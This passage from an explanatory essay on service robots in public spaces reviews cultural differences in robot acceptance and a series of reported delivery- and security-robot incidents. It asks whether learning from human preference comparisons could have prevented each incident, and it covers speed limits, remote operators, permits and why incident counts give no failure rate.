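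People within a country also differ, often by more than the countries do. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* surveyed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan, who looked at a picture of a cleaning robot and rated on a seven-point scale whether they would accept such robots in their city. The average was 5.74 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan, a statistically significant difference. But the standard deviations were 1.52 and 1.25, so nationality accounts for only about 1% of the variation in answers. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen German would be more accepting than a randomly chosen Japanese person about 56% of the time.

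Nationality mattered more in the experiment with Arab and German participants, where it accounted for about 15% of the variation in distance from the robots. That figure could be far off because the experiment had only 24 participants. Regardless of nationality, those who preferred the closer robots in the second experiment had scored lower on a scale of negative attitudes towards robots (2.75) than those who preferred the more distant ones (3.68).

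The same person can also want different things on different days. *Perceived Interpersonal Distances* (Chen, Lee and Rahman, 2023) tested 100 Taiwanese and 100 Southeast Asian participants and found that interpersonal distance depended on the other person's gender and on whether people wore masks.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PopNavShift*, studied the effect of being in a hurry. They gave a language model 600 invented personal profiles, had it answer questions about meeting a robot, and turned the answers into settings for simulated pedestrians, such as walking speed and willingness to yield. Then they compared three robots: one that reacted late, one that pulled aside early, and one that shared the adjustment with pedestrians.

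Tan and colleagues put the person in 202 of the profiles under a deadline and changed nothing else. This reversed 22.4% of the rankings between pairs of robots when the robots were judged by their average delay to pedestrians, but only 8.6% when they were judged by their own travel time. A robot that suits a campus at noon may be the wrong one ten minutes before an exam, and an engineer who looks only at its travel time may not notice. The pedestrians were synthetic, and the researchers warn against reading the results as estimates for real cities or cultures.

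Nationality is still useful because a robot needs a default before it knows anything about the person in front of it, and even a small difference between averages affects many people over thousands of encounters. For the passing side, the country gives a good first guess, which an hour of watching pedestrians can confirm or correct. For distance, differences between people matter at least as much as the place. In the example with five local answers, the combined estimate was 0.79 m, but a robot would have to keep about 1.05 m to satisfy 80% of the people there. That is more than the general estimate of 1.0 m.

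## Failures of service robots in public places

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who had agreed to meet a robot or to judge one on a screen. Service robots on pavements and in shopping centres work among people who never agreed to encounter them, and a few of these robots have blocked, hit or injured people.

The published failures have four main causes: a robot misperceives its surroundings, a company runs its fleet badly (for instance, remote staff steer a robot into something), a robot breaks a written rule, or a robot breaks an unwritten norm. Better human comparisons mostly help with unwritten norms, and only if raters can see the relevant difference in behavior, the pairs vary it separately from other things, the reward model can represent it, and the raters' answers reflect what the people present expect.

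### A red light and a wall of glass

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot drove onto a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, the bus and the robot collided, and standing passengers fell. *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (Daily Baltic, 2026) gives the municipal transport company's count of up to nine injured. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) changes this to "at least nine".

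Starship Technologies, which operates the robot, blamed the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. It rerouted its robots to avoid the junction while it investigated, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents.

The two companies disagree about what happened next. The transport company says that the robot drove away, which may be an offence. *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026), published by the public broadcaster ERR, also reports that the robot left before the police arrived. Starship says its data show that the robot moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. Both accounts could be true if the police took longer than that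 to arrive.

The robot broke a written rule because its perception was faulty. Better comparisons would not have prevented the accident, because even a huge penalty for crossing on red has no effect when the software misclassifies the light as green. None of the four conditions covers this perception failure, since they concern what a robot learns about people's expectations. The injured people were inside a bus, so a reward based on clearance from pedestrians would not have accounted for them. Asking raters to compare a robot that waits beside the bus with one that continues its delivery could have helped the robot respond after the accident.

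Perception also failed in Chicago on 22 March 2026, when a Serve Robotics robot drove through the glass wall of a bus shelter. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) reports the company's explanation that three sensors failed at the same time. Vijay Kumar, a roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania, adds that clean glass is harder for robots to detect than dirty glass. No rater would have preferred the route through the glass, so the robot had nothing to learn from comparisons. Serve has since made its robots slow down near shelters.

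Two days later, a robot from Coco Robotics broke the glass of another Chicago shelter. Coco said that poor light made the glass hard to detect and that a remote operator had chosen to steer around a post by going through the shelter. This was mainly a failure of fleet operation, and Coco responded by telling its operators never to drive through shelters. It also shows a risk in learning from takeovers, as FlowPilot-HP does, because such a method would have treated the operator's route through the shelter as preferred unless someone removed it from the data.

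### An attendant knocked down in Arizona

According to a lawsuit summarised from court records in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), a Starship robot crossed in front of Trudy Perez, then a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University, on 22 September 2023. She alleges that when she tried to walk behind the robot, it suddenly reversed into her lower leg and knocked her down. She says her injuries are permanent.

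Press reports differ on how often the robot hit her. The headline of Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, uses the phrase "repeatedly striking". The police report quoted in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* describes the robot reversing towards her again while she was still on the ground, which does not establish that it hit her again. According to that report, a Starship employee asked for her contact details so he could offer her insurance information and promo codes.

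The cause is still undetermined. The complaint attributes the incident to defective software and sensors and to an unnamed remote operator who either failed to intervene or steered the robot backwards. It also alleges that Starship broke a written rule by failing to yield to a pedestrian.

If the sensors missed Perez or an operator was steering, comparisons could not have helped. If the software detected her and reversed anyway, they might have, provided that some pairs showed a person *behind* the robot. In the Munich study of yielding, people readily understood a short backward movement as a courtesy, but they were in front of the robot. An engineer with only such clips could end up with a reward for backing up wherever anyone happens to be standing. The failed condition would be the one about pairs, because none of them varied where the person stood. (Nothing suggests that the robot in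 Arizona was trying to give way.)

### Too many robots on one pavement

In early September 2026, a runner in Chicago filmed several Coco robots blocking the pavement. Coco blamed a "sidewalk deployment error" that made several robots change routes simultaneously as they left their station (ABC7 Chicago, *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk*, 2026). The company said it cleared the robots within minutes, corrected the routing and added safeguards.

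This was a failure of fleet operation, and an ordinary comparison, which shows a single robot in each clip, could not have revealed it. For example, on a pavement 2.4 m wide, one robot 0.6 m wide would leave 1.8 m free, which most raters would find acceptable. Three such robots side by side would leave 0.6 m, too little for most wheelchairs, although each behaves exactly like the robot in the clip.

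Raters can't see the harm of crowding in clips that show a single robot, and a reward model can't represent it without an input for the other robots. An engineer could show raters groups of robots and add that input, but even robots that follow social norms may have nowhere to go if a dispatcher sends ten of them down a narrow pavement at once. A better remedy is to limit how many robots the dispatcher may send to one stretch of pavement.

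Even when robots don't block the way, the small delays they cause add up. If each encounter delays a pedestrian by 2 seconds, she will hardly notice one a day, but thirty add up to a minute. A rater who judges one pair doesn't say whether she would accept the same behaviour for the thirtieth time that day. This problem may grow, since Starship plans to expand from 2,700 robots to 12,000 by 2027, according to Enterprise Estonia's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*.

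Robots from different companies can also get in each other's way. On 27 December 2024, a Waymo robotaxi hit a Serve delivery robot at low speed in West Hollywood. The delivery robot had reportedly moved into the turning lane as the taxi approached, according to AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics*. It is unclear from the report whether one vehicle failed to detect the other or mispredicted its path. In either case, neither vehicle could have learned much about the other from comparisons of how robots treat pedestrians.

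### Kerb ramps and mobility scooters

An incident in Pittsburgh provides a much stronger case for using human comparisons. On 21 October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue. A Starship robot was stopped on the ramp where the pavement slopes down to the road. In an essay hosted by NCDJ, a centre for disability journalism, she writes that the robot didn't move as the walk signal ended, and that she was still in the road when the traffic light turned green. She got out by forcing her wheelchair up the kerb beside the ramp.

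The University of Pittsburgh paused its tests that day, as The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019) reported. The Spoon mentions a second wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, who said a Starship robot had blocked her on a pavement earlier that month. It is less clear how much of Ackerman's ramp the robot obstructed. Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* cites a report that it "partially blocked" the ramp, but a wheelchair user may need the full width. The tests resumed after Starship changed its software.

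The robot broke an unwritten norm against waiting where others need to pass. A few comparisons could have taught it this norm, each pairing a clip of a robot waiting on the ramp with a clip of one waiting a metre to the side. The clips would have had to show a wheelchair, and some of the raters would have had to use one. Someone who can step up a kerb would find the two robots about equally polite, so her answer would not reflect what a wheelchair user expects.

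A small pool can easily lack such raters. If 2% of the people in an area use a wheelchair, a random group of ten raters will include at least one of them only 18% of the time, and a group of fifty 64% of the time. FAPL's ten roboticists were not a random sample. Engineers therefore have to recruit wheelchair users deliberately, or involve them earlier. Ackerman later studied the problem as a co-author of *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues, 2021), which examines how small vehicles affect public space.

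A robot that stands still can also obstruct people who can't see it. The disability rights lawyer Girma (2020) describes meeting one while walking with her guide dog. She hoped it would detect her and roll away, but it stayed put, and the dog, which had not been trained for robots, sat down. There was no collision, so the encounter would count as a success under many safety measures. Comparisons could have taught the robot to move aside, but sighted raters might well have accepted a stationary robot because they could walk around it.

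On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood, California, when a Serve delivery robot repeatedly swerved into his path and then braked, causing the scooter to hit it. His video had more than 26 million views within two weeks, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025).

Fox Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter* reports that Chaney told the agency Storyful the robot then backed into him. Serve said the robot stopped "after attempting to cede the right of way", according to Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025). *Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility Scooter*, on the news aggregator Particle.news, adds that Serve denied the robot had reversed,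 blamed a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's intent, and promised an accessibility council to bring in disabled people's views.

If Serve is right, the robot already had a rule to give way but applied it badly, and so broke the norm of yielding. The immediate cause was faulty perception, which here includes predicting where people will go. Comparisons can't correct a wrong prediction, but they could teach the robot what to do when the prediction is uncertain. In Kaiser and colleagues' experiment, people hesitated much less when the robot moved aside before it stopped. Raters could compare a robot that stops in the scooter's path with one that stops against the wall. The pairs have to vary *where* the robot stops separately from *whether* it stops, or the reward may treat every stop as polite.

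### One robot on several hospital wards

Most of these cases became public because someone was hurt or filmed the robot. Field studies can show milder conflicts that never make the news. For *Robots in Organizations* (2008), Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi spent 15 months studying a delivery robot in a hospital. Staff on the wards for new mothers welcomed it, while staff on medical wards, which included cancer patients, resented it. The medical wards had more crowded corridors, and their staff found it harder to fit interruptions into their work. Some staff also complained that the robot kept going when a person would have made way.

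The robot broke an unwritten norm by driving on where others make way, and human comparisons might have helped correct this. But an engineer who had collected comparisons only on the wards for new mothers could have concluded that nothing was wrong. The reward model also needs an input for how busy the ward is. People also resented the robot for interrupting them when they had no time for it, and comparisons of trajectories would not have fixed that.

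The field study *Is Robot Labor Labor?* describes a delivery robot that honked, another failure that nobody would report as an accident. This robot too probably broke an unwritten norm. Raters could compare a robot that honks with one that waits or goes around, but the clips would need sound, because in a silent clip the honking robot appears to be waiting.

### Situations that no pair showed

On 7 July 2016, a security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. The robot, a Knightscope K5, was about 1.5 m tall and weighed about 136 kg. The boy's mother said that the robot hit his head, knocked him face down, kept moving and ran over his right foot, which swelled but did not break (Farber, 2016, *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*).

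The company's incident report (Knightscope, 2016) gives a different account, in which the child ran towards the robot, the robot veered left to avoid him, and he then ran backwards into its front. The robot stopped and the child fell. KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident* reports that Knightscope also said footage from the robot did not show it knocking him down. The shopping centre temporarily took its robots out of service.

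If the mother's account is right, the robot failed to detect a child on the floor, and comparisons would not have helped. If Knightscope's account is right, the robot veered gently aside and the child ran backwards into it. Raters might well have approved of veering, since it works with adults, who seldom run backwards. Raters who had seen a toddler in the clip might have preferred a robot that stops several metres away, but comparisons could have revealed this only if the pairs varied the kind of person the robot meets.

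Random sampling rarely finds such cases. If a situation comes up in one encounter in 10,000, a set of 500 randomly chosen pairs has about a 5% chance of including it. Active query selection doesn't solve this, because the program can only choose among scenes the simulator can produce. Kumar says of robot software in general that "millions of things" can go wrong and that developers find them very hard to predict.

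In September 2022, someone filmed a Serve robot driving through an area closed off by police tape. The tape marks a written prohibition, which the robot violated either because it didn't detect the tape or because nobody had told it (or a remote operator) what tape means. An engineer can write this rule down, which is more direct than teaching it through comparisons. The four conditions therefore matter little in this case, because there was no unwritten norm to learn.

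A common fallback for robots in unfamiliar situations is to stop and wait for help. Stopping works in many places, but it trapped Ackerman in the road and put the robot in front of Chaney's scooter. In March 2022, a freight train hit a Starship robot that had reportedly become stranded on a railway crossing in Oregon, according to the AI Incident Database's *Starship Technologies*. That entry doesn't establish why the robot got stuck, so the cause could be a problem with perception or fleet operation. Comparisons could teach a robot where not to wait, though they would not free it once it was stuck.

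Recordings of accidents could supply the missing comparison pairs. Starship cited its own data after the collision in Tallinn, and Knightscope cited its own footage of the toddler. Engineers could cut such recordings into clips and ask raters, including the people who were there, what the robot should have done. Other researchers can do this only if companies share the recordings, which they don't always do. After a Starship robot scuffed a car's bumper in Texas in 2020, the company reportedly refused to release the video. Outsiders therefore don't know what caused the accident or whether any comparison could have prevented it.

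### Hard limits, remote staff and permits

Operators supplement learned social norms with fixed rules. In Chicago, Serve and Coco told CBS News that their robots go no faster than 5 miles per hour and slow down near pedestrians. A speed limit works whatever the reward model has learned, and it reduces the damage when perception fails. But a robot can obey the limit and still pass unpleasantly close to people. Five miles per hour is about 2.2 m/s, faster than most people walk, and by the illustrative rule from the discussion of personal space, a robot at that speed should leave about 1.2 m of clearance.

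A large fixed minimum distance can leave a robot stuck in a narrow place, so operators could combine a small fixed minimum with a learned preference for keeping more distance.

Remote staff can handle situations that the software doesn't recognise. Arizona law requires companies to have someone who actively monitors each delivery robot and can take control of it. The Arizona lawsuit and the second shelter crash in Chicago show that an operator may still react too late or choose the wrong path. An operator who relies on the robot's cameras may also know less than a bystander about what is behind the robot.

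Cities control where robots operate and on what terms. City of Chicago (2022) describes a pilot programme in which companies need a licence and two city departments jointly manage the terms. WBEZ found that the permits require companies to report injuries and that the departments review the companies' monthly reports. Josh Robertson, a resident who started a petition against the robots, wants the city to pause the programme until it releases data on safety and accessibility. The programme ends in May 2027 unless the city council extends it.

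Permits can also address whether a neighbourhood wants the robots at all, which comparisons of trajectories leave out. In one Chicago ward, residents who answered an alderman's survey overwhelmingly opposed more robots, according to GovTech's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. Robots that pass people more considerately might reduce that opposition, but some of those residents may object to sharing the pavement with any robot.

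Much of the US law on pavement robots is state law, and by 2021 ten states and the District of Columbia had explicitly allowed them. Such laws can specify who must yield and who must supervise the robot, but hardly how early it should move aside.

Technical standards leave similar gaps. ISO 13482, a 2014 international standard, sets safety requirements for personal care robots, including mobile robots that serve people. To meet it, manufacturers must identify hazards, including wrong decisions by the robot, and reduce the risks through design, protective measures and instructions. The International Organization for Standardization has since drafted a revision for service robots more generally. A manufacturer can use such a standard to check whether its robot stops before hitting someone, but not to determine who should go first at a doorway.

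Some unwritten norms become written rules after a failure. "Do not wait on a kerb ramp" is easy to state once a wheelchair user has pointed out the problem, and a robot can be programmed to obey it without a learned reward. Human comparisons remain useful for the parts that are hard to state, such as how far from the ramp to wait on a crowded corner.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

These cases say little about how often robots fail. A rate requires a complete count of failures and a measure of exposure, such as distance driven or people met. Companies publish some exposure figures, but the failures recorded beside them come from sources with very different rules:

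| Robots | Exposure | Recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starship, early tests up to 2016 | over 5,000 miles and 400,000 people met | no reported accidents |
| Starship, total by the company's own count | over 9 million deliveries | five entries in the AI Incident Database |
| Coco, all cities up to March 2026 | over 1 million miles | one collision with a structure like a bus shelter |
| Coco and Serve, Chicago in 2025 | nearly 30,000 miles | "a handful" of safety incidents |

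Starship's five entries can't be used to calculate a failure rate because the list is incomplete. It leaves out the blocked ramp in Pittsburgh and a collision in Tallinn in April 2020, when a robot struck the wheel of a turning bus without injuring anyone. The Tallinn collision has no published cause either, so it isn't evidence for or against learning norms from human comparisons.

The Chicago figures come closer to a rate because they cover one city and one year. If "a handful" means five, the robots had one reported incident per 6,000 miles. With so few incidents, chance alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 2,600 miles to one per 18,500. The companies also supplied the reports themselves, and their accounts sometimes differ from those of the other people involved. One man said he needed stitches and a tetanus shot after tripping over a Serve robot while trying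 to catch a bus. Serve said that he "simply walked away" with no visible marks, though it later processed a claim for him. It is unclear whether the robot had stopped in a bad place or he overlooked it in his hurry. If the robot's position was the problem, asking people to compare places for it to wait might have helped, provided that some clips showed people running for a bus.

None of these figures measures how often robots break unwritten norms. To estimate that rate, a city could pick ordinary encounters at random and ask bystanders whether the robot behaved acceptably. If 15 out of 300 objected, the true share would probably lie between 3% and 8%. The city would also have to include people who already avoid the street because of the robots.
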